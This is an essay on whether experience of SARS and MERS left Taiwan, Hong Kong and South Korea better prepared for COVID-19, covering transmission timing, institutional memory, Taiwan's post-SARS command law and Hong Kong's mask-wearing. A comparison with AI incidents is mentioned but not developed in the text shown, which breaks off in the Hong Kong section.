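# Does experience of a smaller crisis prepare institutions for a new one? SARS, MERS, COVID-19 and AI incidents

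## SARS, MERS and COVID-19, and how an institution remembers a crisis

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and COVID-19 are respiratory diseases, each caused by a different coronavirus. SARS spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 and then died out. MERS emerged in the Middle East in 2012 and caused a large hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and became a pandemic within three months.

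Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea recorded very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and a common explanation is that SARS or MERS had prepared them. Experience alone can't explain the low deaths, because Canada and mainland China also went through SARS and both were slow to respond in 2020. If the earlier outbreaks did help, the minor incidents that AI systems have begun to cause might also prepare institutions for a larger one.

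### The three outbreaks

The first SARS patients fell ill in November 2002, and by July 2003 health authorities had stopped the disease. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives these final counts for six places:

| Place | Probable cases | Deaths | Health workers among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | 1,002 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 386 |
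| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 68 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 109 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 97 |
| South Korea | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 8,096 | 774 | 1,706 |

The top five rows hold about 98% of the world's cases. The city of Hong Kong lost almost as many people as the whole of mainland China. Taiwan's official toll of 37 deaths is less certain than it looks. After July 2003, Taiwan removed 325 cases from its list. Of these, 135 had incomplete laboratory information, and 101 of those 135 patients had died. The epidemic may well have felt worse to Taiwanese doctors and officials than the official toll implies.

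South Korea had three SARS cases, all in people infected abroad, and no deaths. Good preparation may have had little to do with this outcome. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* attributes the escape of most countries with imported cases mainly to the absence of a superspreading event, in which one patient infects many others. South Korea's formative crisis came twelve years later, when MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022). MERS passes between people less easily than SARS, mostly through close contact, and *Epidemic Models of Contact Tracing* notes that a large share of cases clustered in hospitals and clinics. COVID-19 was far larger, with about 6.2 million deaths worldwide according to Witek and Schwartz.

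### When patients become infectious

SARS could be stopped largely because of when people transmitted it relative to their symptoms. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled an outbreak in which health authorities have only two tools: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Whether these tools work depends largely on two numbers. The first, the basic reproduction number or R0, is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. The second, θ (theta), is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never develop any. If every patient is isolated as soon as symptoms start, each still infects an average of R0 × θ others, so isolation alone ends the outbreak only if that product is below one.

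For SARS in Hong Kong, Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 at 2 to 4 and θ at less than 11%, so their product is at most about 0.44. Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, which gave doctors several days to find and isolate them. In the model, any delay between symptoms and isolation raises θ. These delays were long in Hong Kong at first but shortened as public announcements urged people to seek care early. θ therefore depends partly on the virus and partly on how fast a health system works, and preparation could affect that speed.

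COVID-19 was much harder to contain by isolating people once they had symptoms. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020) estimated that 44% of infections occurred before the source had symptoms, with a wide confidence interval of 25% to 69%. Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee (2020), in *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures*, collected early estimates of R0 that include 2.2 and, from a later review, a median of about 2.8. At an R0 of 2.8, each case would infect an average of 1.2 people before having symptoms, so the epidemic would grow even if every case were perfectly isolated once symptoms began. At 2.2, the average falls just below one, but this margin is of no practical use because real isolation is neither complete nor immediate. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*,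 later attributed more than half of all transmission to people who had no symptoms at the time.

Contact tracing in Taiwan showed that COVID-19 spread earlier in the illness than SARS had. Cheng, Jian and colleagues (2020), in *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan*, followed 2,761 close contacts of the island's first 100 patients. Twenty-two of them caught the virus, and in every case contact had begun before the patient's sixth day of illness. None of the 852 people whose contact began later caught it. With SARS, the risk of transmission had stayed low until after the fifth day.

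Officials with SARS experience therefore found COVID-19 partly familiar. Wilder-Smith and colleagues note that the two viruses were closely related and spread by droplets, and that both diseases had an incubation period of about five days and were most dangerous for the old and the already ill. Contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment for hospital staff were useful again. Temperature checks, which Singapore had made compulsory in schools and at the entrances to public buildings in 2003, were poorly suited to COVID-19 because people could be infectious before they had a fever. SARS had also spread mainly inside hospitals, whereas 81% of the confirmed patients in China's early COVID-19 data had mild disease, which surveillance easily misses.

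### Law, personnel and public habits

The standard definition of institutional memory, from Walsh and Ungson (1991), is "stored information from an organization's history" that people can apply to present choices. An organisation keeps this information in its laws, procedures, staff and culture. Tsuei (2020), in *How previous epidemics enable timelier COVID-19 responses*, applied this idea to the pandemic. Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2017), in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories*, distinguish "static" memory, which is held in files and procedures, from "dynamic" memory, which people maintain by retelling and reinterpreting what happened. Static memory, such as an archived inquiry report, is useful only if someone knows about it and consults it.

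After an epidemic, institutional memory survives mainly in law, personnel and public habits. Public habits fit the term only loosely, since the public is not an organisation, but a government can draw on what citizens already know how to do.

Law here includes powers, agencies and budgets. A statute that already sets out who takes command, who may order a quarantine and who may see travel records saves a government weeks of argument. Law is also the carrier of memory most likely to outlast the people who wrote it. The usual danger is that an agency keeps its name and mandate but loses money, specialists and independence. Witek and Schwartz argue that something like this happened to preparedness bodies in Canada and the United States. New rules can also be forgotten when they are added to old ones. Alastair Stark, a political scientist, studied what became of the lessons from four public inquiries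 into crises, including Ontario's inquiry into SARS. ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019) summarises his finding that reforms that had to fit into complicated existing legislation, such as planning law, were already falling out of use.

Personnel means the people who lived through the crisis or whom the government hired because of it. They can recognise what an ambiguous report might mean and know whom to telephone, but they eventually leave. Stark's interviewees most often blamed forgetting on staff turnover and restructuring. The losses were heaviest in central departments, where ambitious officials move on quickly, and lighter in expert agencies, where specialists tend to stay. A disease control agency will therefore probably remember an epidemic longer than a prime minister's office does. The timing of COVID-19 also mattered, because a doctor or official who was 38 during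 SARS was 55 in early 2020, about the age when people hold senior posts. Ten years later, most of that generation would have retired.

Public habits, such as wearing a mask or staying at home when ill, can take effect before officials make any decision. They also make orders easier to enforce. In a survey from the SARS period that Wilder-Smith and colleagues cite, 90% of respondents in Singapore and Hong Kong were willing to go into quarantine if necessary. These habits fade as people become less afraid and as children grow up with no memory of the event, and a ministry cannot renew them through funding alone.

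Memory can also do harm. Corbett and colleagues cite older research in which past experience narrows the solutions an organisation will consider, and Stark (2024) argues that some forgetting is beneficial. An agency that followed its experience of SARS too closely might have concentrated on thermometers and hospital wards and waited for visibly ill people to arrive.

### Windows and atrophy

Political scientists have a fairly well developed account of why laws change after disasters. Thomas Birkland calls such a disaster a focusing event because it draws attention to a problem that specialists had known about for years. John Kingdon's related idea is the policy window, a short period when a government can pass measures that were politically impossible before. Neither Birkland nor Kingdon claims that the government will act, and many windows close with nothing done.

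Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. Witek and Schwartz describe two schools of thought. One expects lasting change, because a crisis creates new institutions and new groups with a stake in them. The other expects atrophy of vigilance, the gradual loss of precautions when no further incident occurs. On this theory, which Witek and Schwartz take from the sociologist William Freudenburg, vigilance begins to relax within one or two years, and the decline is well advanced within ten. George Busenberg, who studied oil-spill regulation in Alaska for two decades after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, found a possible remedy in what he called sentinel organisations. These are permanent, independent bodies whose only job is to keep watch, such as advisory councils that the government must maintain.

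The timetable gives a rough prediction for 2020. SARS had ended more than sixteen years earlier, so places that had experienced only SARS should have lost most of their vigilance. South Korea, less than five years after MERS, should have kept much of its own. The test is imperfect because any new scare can interrupt the decline, and the 2009 influenza pandemic was a scare nearly everywhere. Still, if Taiwan or Hong Kong was well prepared in January 2020, simple decay cannot explain it, and something must have maintained the memory of SARS there.

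### What the claim requires

The claim that SARS or MERS left a place better prepared for COVID-19 is a causal one with three parts: the place did better than others, a change it made after the earlier crisis was in use in 2020, and it would have done worse without that change.

Researchers can often check whether a change was in use, because official decisions leave dates and legal citations. If a health minister invoked a power in January 2020, anyone can look up when the legislature created it and why. It is much harder to know what would have happened in the same place without the earlier crisis, since nobody can observe a Taiwan that never had SARS. Several of the places that SARS hit hardest also had close ties to mainland China, and they might have watched Wuhan anxiously anyway. In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) found that governments responded more quickly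 in countries with SARS experience. To address this objection, they controlled for trade with China and repeated the analysis without Asian countries. These checks help, but they cannot rule out every other difference between countries with and without SARS experience.

The same problem arises within a single country. MERS is an obvious reason why South Koreans put on masks quickly in 2020, but Witek and Schwartz also mention air pollution, the seasonal "yellow dust" and fashion, all of which had already made masks common. We can credit MERS only with the mask-wearing that these would not have produced. Similarly, a government without a standing emergency law can sometimes pass one in a few weeks, in which case having the law already saves only those weeks.

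A delay of a few weeks can make an epidemic much larger. Fraser and colleagues give a formula for the approximate doubling time of an unchecked outbreak. With the earliest estimates for COVID-19, an R0 of 2.2 and 7.5 days between one case and the next, the formula gives a doubling time of a little over four days, so a week's delay roughly triples the outbreak.

That is the argument for treating speed of response as one measure of "better", and it is the measure that memory should affect most directly. Tsuei counted the days from 5 January 2020, when WHO announced a pneumonia of unknown cause in China, to each government's first policy. The average was about 54 days. But a fast response can still be a poor one, and a government that rushed to install fever scanners would score well on speed. Tsuei did not test whether the quicker governments had fewer deaths.

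Deaths in 2020 are closer to what people care about, and they are the fairest test of what governments could have learned from SARS and MERS. Vaccination had barely begun by the end of that year, so governments still relied mostly on isolation, quarantine, masks and distancing, as they had in 2003.

Deaths over the whole pandemic also depend on how many old people accepted a vaccine and how governments gave up containment once the virus had become too contagious to keep out. Governments got no practice in either from SARS, because it ended within months, before there was a vaccine. Hong Kong had very few deaths in 2020 but had done badly by the end of the pandemic, because the virus broke through in 2022.

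## Taiwan: a command centre and emergency powers built after SARS

Taiwan contained SARS for about five weeks in 2003 and then lost control of it inside one Taipei hospital. That failure led Taiwan to rewrite its epidemic law. In January 2020, the government invoked the law's new powers within three weeks of the first reports from Wuhan.

### Hoping Hospital

Between 14 March and 21 April 2003, Taiwan recorded 28 probable SARS cases, most of them in business travellers. Only four had caught the disease on the island, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), an outbreak report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Taiwanese officials were proud of this record and announced "three zeros", including zero deaths, the Taipei Times (2020) later reported.

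By then a laundry worker at Hoping Hospital, a large municipal hospital, was already ill with a fever that had begun on 12 April. He went to the emergency department three times, kept working and slept in the hospital basement. When doctors first admitted him, they diagnosed infectious enteritis, and they moved him to an isolation room for possible SARS only on 18 April. CDC estimated that 930 staff and 10,000 patients and visitors might have come into contact with the virus.

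On 24 April the Taipei city government sealed the hospital with patients, visitors and staff inside, and ordered staff who were elsewhere to return. It had arranged very little for the people it confined. One protest sign carried the words "we don't want to wait for death", and colleagues stopped a nurse from jumping out of an eighth-floor window. SARS spread to eight more hospitals, in many cases apparently through patients whom doctors had discharged or transferred without recognising the disease. By 22 May investigators had traced 137 probable cases and 26 deaths to Hoping.

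The head of the Department of Health, Twu Shiing-jer, resigned in mid-May. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that he took responsibility for the deaths of doctors and nurses and for the shortage of protective gear. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004) put the outbreak at 668 probable cases and 72 deaths, and linked 55% of the cases to health care. Taiwanese accounts still commonly give a toll of about 73 deaths, twice the official figure after the later reclassification.

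Taiwan also quarantined 131,132 people that spring. According to CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), local officials visited or telephoned each person daily, checked temperature records, arranged meals for contacts of patients and watched about 4,000 people by video. They fined 286 people for breaking the rules. Only 133 of those quarantined turned out to have suspected or probable SARS, so quarantine was a very inefficient way to find cases. But it gave local governments practice in supervising large numbers of healthy people at home, and they used much the same routine in 2020.

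### The ruling on quarantine

The legal basis for sealing Hoping was weak. The Communicable Disease Control Act then in force allowed the authorities to send exposed people to "designated places" and to take "other necessary measures", but it did not mention compulsory quarantine. Temporary SARS regulations filled this gap on 2 May, eight days after the sealing, and were backdated to 1 March.

A Hoping physician who had disobeyed the order to return received a demerit, a fine and a three-month suspension, and challenged the Act. Taiwan's constitutional court decided the case eight years later, in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 690* (2011). It held that "necessary measures" included compulsory quarantine and that health authorities could impose it without a judge's approval. The majority reasoned that quarantine protects people rather than punishing them, and that medical specialists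 could decide faster and better than a court. The court also asked for the law to be revised to include a maximum length of quarantine, clear procedures, prompt remedies and compensation.

Four justices wrote dissents that raised concerns about due process. One of them, Hsu Tzong-li, objected that the majority had let officials take away people's freedom without judicial scrutiny. Article 48 of the current Act, which contains a similar power, still sets no maximum length for quarantine. Taiwan therefore entered 2020 with firm authority to quarantine people but weaker safeguards than its court had recommended.

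### Who gives the orders

Taiwan's epidemic law and the agency that applies it, the Taiwan Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC), both date from 1999, before SARS, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. But in 2003 Taiwan still lacked a way to make ministries and city governments act together. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) mentions tensions and overlapping jurisdictions between local and central government. During the outbreak the Department of Health had to improvise, appointing a task force commander and setting up an operations centre after the disease had spread beyond Hoping Hospital.

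The later amendments made that improvisation permanent. According to Taiwan Today, a government news site, the first rules for a Central Epidemic Command Center date from 2004. In August of that year the government approved a permanent home for it, the National Health Command Center, which opened on 18 January 2005 in Taiwan CDC's building and has room for about 100 people. The Central Epidemic Command Center is a temporary body that works there during an epidemic. Separate regulations on its organisation are dated January 2008.

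Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Communicable Disease Control Act* sets out the procedure in Article 17:

1. The health ministry judges that an epidemic, in Taiwan or abroad, is serious enough to require pooled staff and resources.
2. It asks the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, for approval. Article 17 requires no vote in the legislature.
3. The ministry sets up the centre and appoints one person as commander.
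4. The commander directs government bodies at every level, state enterprises, reserve service organisations and civic groups, and can call on the armed forces for support.

Further powers apply only while the centre exists. Local governments must follow the commander's instructions when they close schools, limit gatherings or restrict traffic, and a mayor facing another outbreak like the one at Hoping hospital would now take orders from the centre. On the commander's instructions, officials can take over hospitals and public buildings as isolation sites, call up staff, and requisition private land, vehicles and medical supplies in return for compensation. They can also sell requisitioned goods at fixed prices.

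The first step allows for an epidemic abroad, so the ministry need not wait for a patient in Taiwan. It activated the centre on 20 January 2020, one day before laboratories confirmed Taiwan's first case. Taiwan CDC (2020) cited community transmission in China and imported cases in Thailand, Japan and South Korea as its reasons.

After SARS, Taiwan also set up a medical network that divides the island into regions and designates hospitals that must accept infectious patients. Lin, Wu and Wu credit the network with expanding capacity to 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from flowing out, and 21,000 beds in ordinary isolation rooms.

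### Practice between epidemics

Most of this had not decayed by 2020, contrary to the theory of atrophy, partly because the government kept using the centre. It activated the centre for pandemic influenza on 28 April 2009, three weeks before Taiwan's first imported case, and the health minister chaired a meeting of officials from the interior, foreign and economic ministries. It did so again for H7N9 avian influenza in 2013, dengue fever in 2015 and the Zika virus in 2016. The longest gap between the start of one activation and the next was about four years.

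Taiwan also practised between outbreaks. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *SARS experience* (2020) mentions regular outbreak drills. According to Taiwan CDC's *NHCC*, the National Health Command Center added a permanent operations team in 2016 to run training and exercises, and by early 2018 the centre was receiving data from the insurance system and from stockpiles. None of this guaranteed success, and dengue infected more than 43,000 people in the year the command centre was activated for it. But the ministries had worked together on an epidemic only a few years before January 2020, so Taiwan is a poor example of institutions retaining lessons for seventeen years without further practice.

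### The SARS generation in office

Chen Chien-jen, Taiwan's vice president in early 2020, is the clearest link between SARS and COVID-19. He is an epidemiologist, and the Taipei Times (2003) reported that he had chaired the government's SARS advisory committee since late March 2003. He became health minister after Twu resigned, about three weeks after Hoping Hospital was sealed. He took over during the hospital outbreaks and oversaw the end of the epidemic and the first reforms.

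Chen influenced the response in 2020, although he had no formal command over it. Scientists called him at night for advice on antiviral drugs, and health officials consulted him about an outbreak on a navy ship, according to The New York Times' *Taiwan's weapon against coronavirus* (2020). He also analysed transmission trends, oversaw vaccine development and test production, and became a trusted public voice, according to The Diplomat (2020). He left office in May, when the first wave was over.

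Other leaders had held different posts during SARS. President Tsai Ing-wen had run the cabinet's Mainland Affairs Council in 2003. Premier Su Tseng-chang had governed Taipei County, which together with Taipei City accounted for 71% of the probable cases by late May 2003. *Taiwan's CECC* (Mai, 2020) reported that Chang Shan-chwen, who led the command centre's expert panel, said "a lot of feelings" welled up on the anniversary of the sealing of Hoping Hospital.

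The commander, Health Minister Chen Shih-chung, does not fit the pattern so well. He had trained as a dentist and became minister only in 2017. In an interview with Health Policy Watch (2021), he attributed Taiwan's readiness mainly to the law, which he called a direct result of SARS. That is true of the command provisions, though not of the whole Act. His case suggests that someone can use a good procedure without having helped to build it, at least when experienced people are available to advise. We can't separate the effect of the law from that of the veterans, since Taiwan had both in 2020.

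### The first weeks of 2020

*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the first 50 days of the government's response to COVID-19. Two of the researchers worked at Taiwan CDC, so the account is well informed but hardly neutral. The dates in the table below come mostly from this article and from Lin, Wu and Wu. The last column classifies each measure by origin.

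| Date | Measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Officials board direct flights from Wuhan and check passengers | SARS: an extension of airport screening from 2003 |
| 12 January 2020 | Taiwan CDC's laboratory cuts the time for a test from 24 hours to four | Partly SARS and MERS: earlier work on both viruses; the test itself was new |
| 15 January | The government lists the disease as Category V, which requires reporting and permits quarantine | The 1999 Act, as amended after SARS |
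| 20 January | The command centre opens | SARS |
| 23 January to 6 February | Entry bans, first for Wuhan residents and finally for all Chinese visitors | New decisions under existing border powers |
| From 24 January | Arrivals from Hubei and contacts of patients stay at home for 14 days | SARS; tracking by mobile phone was new |
| From 24 January | A ban on mask exports, then requisition and rationing | Requisition powers tied to the post-SARS centre; rationing improvised with insurance cards |
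| Late January | Doctors see patients' recent travel when they open insurance records | Insurance from 1995; the link was improvised |
| 12 February | Taiwan CDC searches insurance records for missed cases | Improvised |

Most of the measures at the top of the table came from Taiwan's experience of SARS. The government took them before anyone knew how dangerous the new disease was, and several in effect repeated what it had done in 2003. Airport health screening caught the first patient, a woman who arrived from Wuhan on 20 January with a fever and cough, and she went straight to hospital. But because COVID-19 spreads so early in the illness, the two-week home quarantine mattered more than screening.

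Taiwan did not build its insurance system in response to SARS. The system covers more than 99% of residents, has a single public payer and receives claims from clinics within 24 hours, so it provided a nearly live record of who was seeing a doctor and why. When the command centre asked for travel histories, the insurance agency could load them from the immigration database and show them to every doctor. A country with the same command law but many private insurers could not have done this in a few weeks. In AmCham Taiwan's *Learning from the Past* (2020), Chen Chien-jen described immigration and insurance data as central to contact tracing, along with police and mobile phone records.

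People in Taiwan began buying masks at once, a habit they shared with people in Hong Kong, although Taiwan CDC was advising that healthy people needed them only in hospitals and crowded indoor places. The government then requisitioned domestic production, paid for 60 new production lines and had pharmacies sell a fixed ration to each resident who showed an insurance card. Daily capacity rose from 2.44 million masks on 22 January to 13 million in early March. Lin, Wu and Wu point out that the scheme made little provision for people in rural areas, where there were fewer outlets.

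The search of 12 February was perhaps the most inventive step. Taiwan CDC searched the insurance database for patients with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza or had not responded to treatment, and identified 113 people to test. One tested positive on 15 February and died the same day. Tests of his family found three more infections, including a brother without symptoms. In 2003 an unrecognised patient at Hoping had set off an outbreak of 137 cases. In 2020 investigators found the cluster before it had spread beyond one family, although luck must have played some part, because the man had been ill before anyone thought to test him.

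### The Special Act

Taiwan's response relied on the existing law for its first eight weeks. On 25 February 2020 the legislature added a Special Act for COVID-19. Two days later the premier raised the command centre to its highest level, which required every ministry to send a representative.

Article 7 of the Special Act let the commander take whatever measures were necessary, but barely defined what that meant. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights called for resistance to "blank-cheque" authorisation, and some legislators proposed stricter rules. Lin, Wu and Wu share much of this concern. They argue that the centre had no legal basis for threatening to publish the names of quarantined people who had travelled "unnecessarily", and that existing immigration law did not justify stopping medical staff, teachers and students from going abroad. They also doubt that "necessary measures" covered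 linking national databases, and note that the people affected had no way to appeal.

In March, the Taipei Times (2020) reported an official defence of one such ban. The defence traced Article 7 to an older disaster law that lets commanders "take any necessary response measures", and it also relied on Interpretation No. 690. The second argument is weak because the court had upheld one specific measure, quarantine, and had asked for tighter rules around it. Shin-Rou Lin, a legal scholar who later reviewed the three years of COVID-19 quarantine, records concerns that quarantine in those years weakened the rule of law compared with the measure the court had approved.

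Defenders have a better argument when they compare the special statute with the alternative. The opposition wanted President Tsai to issue emergency decrees under the constitution, and she declined. The statute at least went through the legislature, which mattered in a country that had lived under martial law until 1987. Still, the dispute shows that the post-SARS reforms settled who was in command but not how far the commander's powers extended.

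### Other explanations

Taiwan is an island, and islands can close their borders more easily. New Zealand, which SARS barely touched, also had very few deaths in 2020. But Taiwan was unusually exposed for an island. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) counts 850,000 citizens living in mainland China and 2.71 million visitors from there in 2019, and early forecasts predicted that Taiwan would have the second-highest number of imported cases outside China. Geography made closing the border effective, but it does not explain why the government began checking flights on the day China reported the outbreak.

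Distrust of Beijing explains that part better. Lin, Wu and Wu name it as a reason for Taiwan's caution, along with the island's exclusion from WHO, which left the government used to relying on its own judgement. But some of the distrust came from SARS. Chan Chang-chuan, dean of public health at National Taiwan University, told Taiwan Today that China's concealment in 2003 had made Taiwan "highly suspicious" of Chinese data in 2020. Political hostility after the change of government in 2016 added to the distrust. Some suspicion would surely have existed without SARS, but nobody can say how much.

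Both explanations can be checked against 2003, when Taiwan was also an island, outside WHO and led by a government that distrusted Beijing, yet its response failed at Hoping. These conditions were not enough in 2003, though they may have been necessary in 2020. The changes between those years included the command law, the hospital network and the experience of the people in charge. They also included better testing technology and better computers in the insurance system, which would have come without SARS.

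A fair guess is that the standing law saved between one and five weeks. The legislature passed the Special Act 36 days after the centre opened. At the doubling time given earlier for COVID-19, a little over four days, an unchecked outbreak would double about eight times in 36 days. This is an upper estimate of what the law saved, since legislators without any command law might have hurried, as the government did with the temporary rules of 2003, and officials could have screened flights in the meantime.

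### After 2020

*How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Taiwan had recorded 440 cases and seven deaths by 6 June 2020 and had found no local case since 13 April. The death toll was still seven at the end of the year. In early May 2021, when Taiwan had recorded 1,153 cases and 12 deaths, Chen Shih-chung told Health Policy Watch that containment was going well.

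In April 2021 the government shortened quarantine for airline crews to three days, and a cluster among pilots and staff at an airport hotel preceded wider spread in Taipei. On 11 May the command centre tightened its rules because of a growing number of local cases with no known source, according to Taiwan Today's *CECC steps up Taiwan's COVID-19 protocols* (2021). In 2003, too, officials had celebrated "three zeros" shortly before a hidden chain of infection came to light.

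Only about 1% of the population had received a vaccine dose when the outbreak began. Supplies were short, and many people had seen no reason to hurry because there was almost no virus on the island. Restrictions and contact tracing brought the outbreak under control over the summer without a full lockdown, though the death toll had reached about 850 by the end of 2021. The procedures built after SARS could still suppress an outbreak of that size, but they had not prepared the government to buy vaccines quickly or persuade old people to take them.

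The Omicron variant ended containment in the spring of 2022. Vaccine coverage was high overall by then but lower among people over 75, who were most likely to die. *Building Resilience through a whole-of-society approach* (Sagara, Stables and Baehr, 2022) puts Taiwan's cumulative deaths at 467 per million by 2 October 2022, or about 11,000 people, more than nine in ten of whom died that year. The rate was far below the 3,000 or more per million in the United States and the United Kingdom, but above the 357 in Japan, which had no SARS outbreak. The government disbanded the command centre on 1 May 2023, after nearly 1,200 days.

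## Hong Kong: public habits, low trust and the wave of 2022

Hong Kong also reformed its health agencies and its epidemic law after SARS, but its government entered 2020 with little public support. Mass protests had continued through the second half of 2019, and early the next year only about a third of residents believed that the government could control COVID-19. Hong Kong still had very few deaths in 2020, probably in large part because ordinary people wore masks months before the law required them to. The city is therefore the best test of whether public habits can preserve the lessons of an epidemic. Those habits were not enough in early 2022, when Hong Kong had one of the deadliest waves of the pandemic.

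### Reforms after SARS

SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong, about eight times Taiwan's official toll. Eight of the dead were health workers. The disease spread through Prince of Wales Hospital, a large teaching hospital, and the Amoy Gardens housing estate.

Hong Kong's government had to fight COVID-19 with a colonial ordinance from 1936. According to *Capacity-Learning Paradox* (Sharma, Wu and Papyshev, 2025), the ordinance dealt mainly with ships and port sanitation and had no provisions for contact tracing or broad limits on movement. The Department of Health and the Hospital Authority, which runs the public hospitals, also kept separate databases, and this slowed analysis and decisions.

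Two inquiries followed. In May 2003 a Legislative Council panel called for an investigation of officials and hospital executives, after nearly all its pro-government members had walked out in protest. A day later the chief executive, Tung Chee-hwa, ordered a separate review by local and foreign experts. This SARS Expert Committee made 44 main recommendations, according to *Evolution and Control of COVID-19 Epidemic in Hong Kong* (Wong, Au and colleagues, 2022).

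The main result was the Centre for Health Protection, which opened in June 2004 and took charge of disease surveillance, epidemic planning and coordination during outbreaks. In *How the lessons of previous epidemics helped successful countries fight covid-19* (Chua, Al Knawy and colleagues, 2021), the Hong Kong epidemiologist Gabriel Leung also credits a clearer chain of command and heavy investment in research. In 2008 the Prevention and Control of Disease Ordinance, usually called Cap. 599, replaced the 1936 law. The ordinance lets the government issue regulations during a public health emergency, and in 2020 officials used it to require quarantine, masks and testing.

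Hospitals improved most visibly. In 2003, 386 health workers caught SARS. In the first 300 days of COVID-19, Wong and colleagues found no case of a health worker in the public system catching the disease from a patient. Thirty-eight health workers caught it outside work in that period, and the infection rate among health workers was about half that of the general population. From 31 December 2019, hospitals isolated patients who had a fever with respiratory illness and had recently been in Wuhan. Supervisors watched staff put on and take off protective clothing. The first outbreak inside a hospital came in December 2020 and involved 12 patients and nine staff.

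Several members of Wong's team work in hospital infection control or at the Centre for Health Protection, so they were partly assessing their own work. Preventing infections in hospital was also easier in one respect than it had been with SARS. Many SARS patients were already in hospital when they became most infectious, whereas people with COVID-19 often passed it on before they saw a doctor. Hospitals were well prepared for outbreaks on their own wards, where SARS had done its worst damage, but COVID-19 was more likely to spread elsewhere.

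### Masks before the mandate

Outside the hospitals, people changed their behaviour at once. Cowling, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions against coronavirus disease 2019 and influenza*, ran three telephone surveys of adults in early 2020, with new respondents each time:

| | 20–23 January | 11–14 February | 10–13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,008 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
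| Wore a mask when going out | 74.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Avoided crowded places | 61.3% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| Confident of protecting themselves | 50.5% | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Believed the Hong Kong government could control the disease | 33.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

Laboratories confirmed Hong Kong's first case on 23 January, the last day of the first survey, so three-quarters of respondents were already wearing masks when the city had at most one known patient. The government made masks compulsory in public places on 15 July, almost six months later.

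In similar surveys, mask use had been 79% during SARS but no more than 10% during the 2009 influenza pandemic. So by late January 2020, people were behaving almost as they had at the height of SARS.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Community Responses during Early Phase of COVID-19 Epidemic, Hong Kong*, found much the same in an online survey. District councillors began sending it to residents within 36 hours of the first confirmed case, and 1,715 people answered over three weeks. Of these, 99% wore masks and 92% avoided travel to mainland China, but only 40% avoided public transport, which most people in Hong Kong need to get to work.

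Both surveys probably overrepresent careful people. Only 15% to 23% of the people Cowling's interviewers approached took part, and Kwok's respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about an epidemic. But this bias cannot easily explain the gap between 10% in 2009 and 74.5% in January 2020, since the telephone surveys used similar methods.

Influenza data can be used to check what people told the interviewers, because the same precautions reduce influenza. Cowling and colleagues estimated that each influenza patient infected an average of 1.28 others in the two weeks before schools closed in late January and 0.72 in the two weeks after, a fall of 44%. School closures in earlier outbreaks had reduced transmission by only about 10% to 16%, so most of the fall must have had other causes. *Impact of early phase COVID-19 precautionary behaviors on seasonal influenza* attributes more of it to avoiding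 crowds than to masks. In its model, avoiding crowds protected 44% of people from infection and masks protected 17%. Influenza returned when the mask mandate ended in March 2023, and Xiong, Cowling and Tsang (2023), in *Influenza Resurgence after Relaxation of Public Health and Social Measures, Hong Kong*, estimated that masks had reduced transmission by about 25%.

A 44% reduction in transmission would not have stopped COVID-19, because at an R0 of 2.2 each patient would still have infected an average of 1.23 others. Stopping it requires a reduction of at least 55%. The rest of the reduction had to come from isolating patients, tracing and quarantining their contacts, and controlling the border, all of which needed a competent health department. Together, these measures and the public's precautions kept the reproduction number at about one for eight weeks, but Cowling and colleagues could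 not separate the effect of each.

### A habit that had lapsed

Mask-wearing in Hong Kong had declined well before COVID-19. In *Practice and technique of using face mask amongst adults in the community*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2020) interviewed 1,500 adults in public places in January and February 2017, when there was no epidemic. Of those questioned about respiratory symptoms, 29.1% said they always wore a mask when they had them. Earlier surveys had found 90.0% in 2003, 92.4% in 2005, 88.7% in 2009 and 39.0% in 2014.

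The decline may be less steep than these figures suggest. Another 19.5% of people in 2017 said they often wore a mask when ill, and the earlier surveys took place during an epidemic or when people were expecting one. Lee's team also watched each participant put on and take off a mask. On average, participants got only six of the 12 recommended steps right, and nobody got all 12 right.

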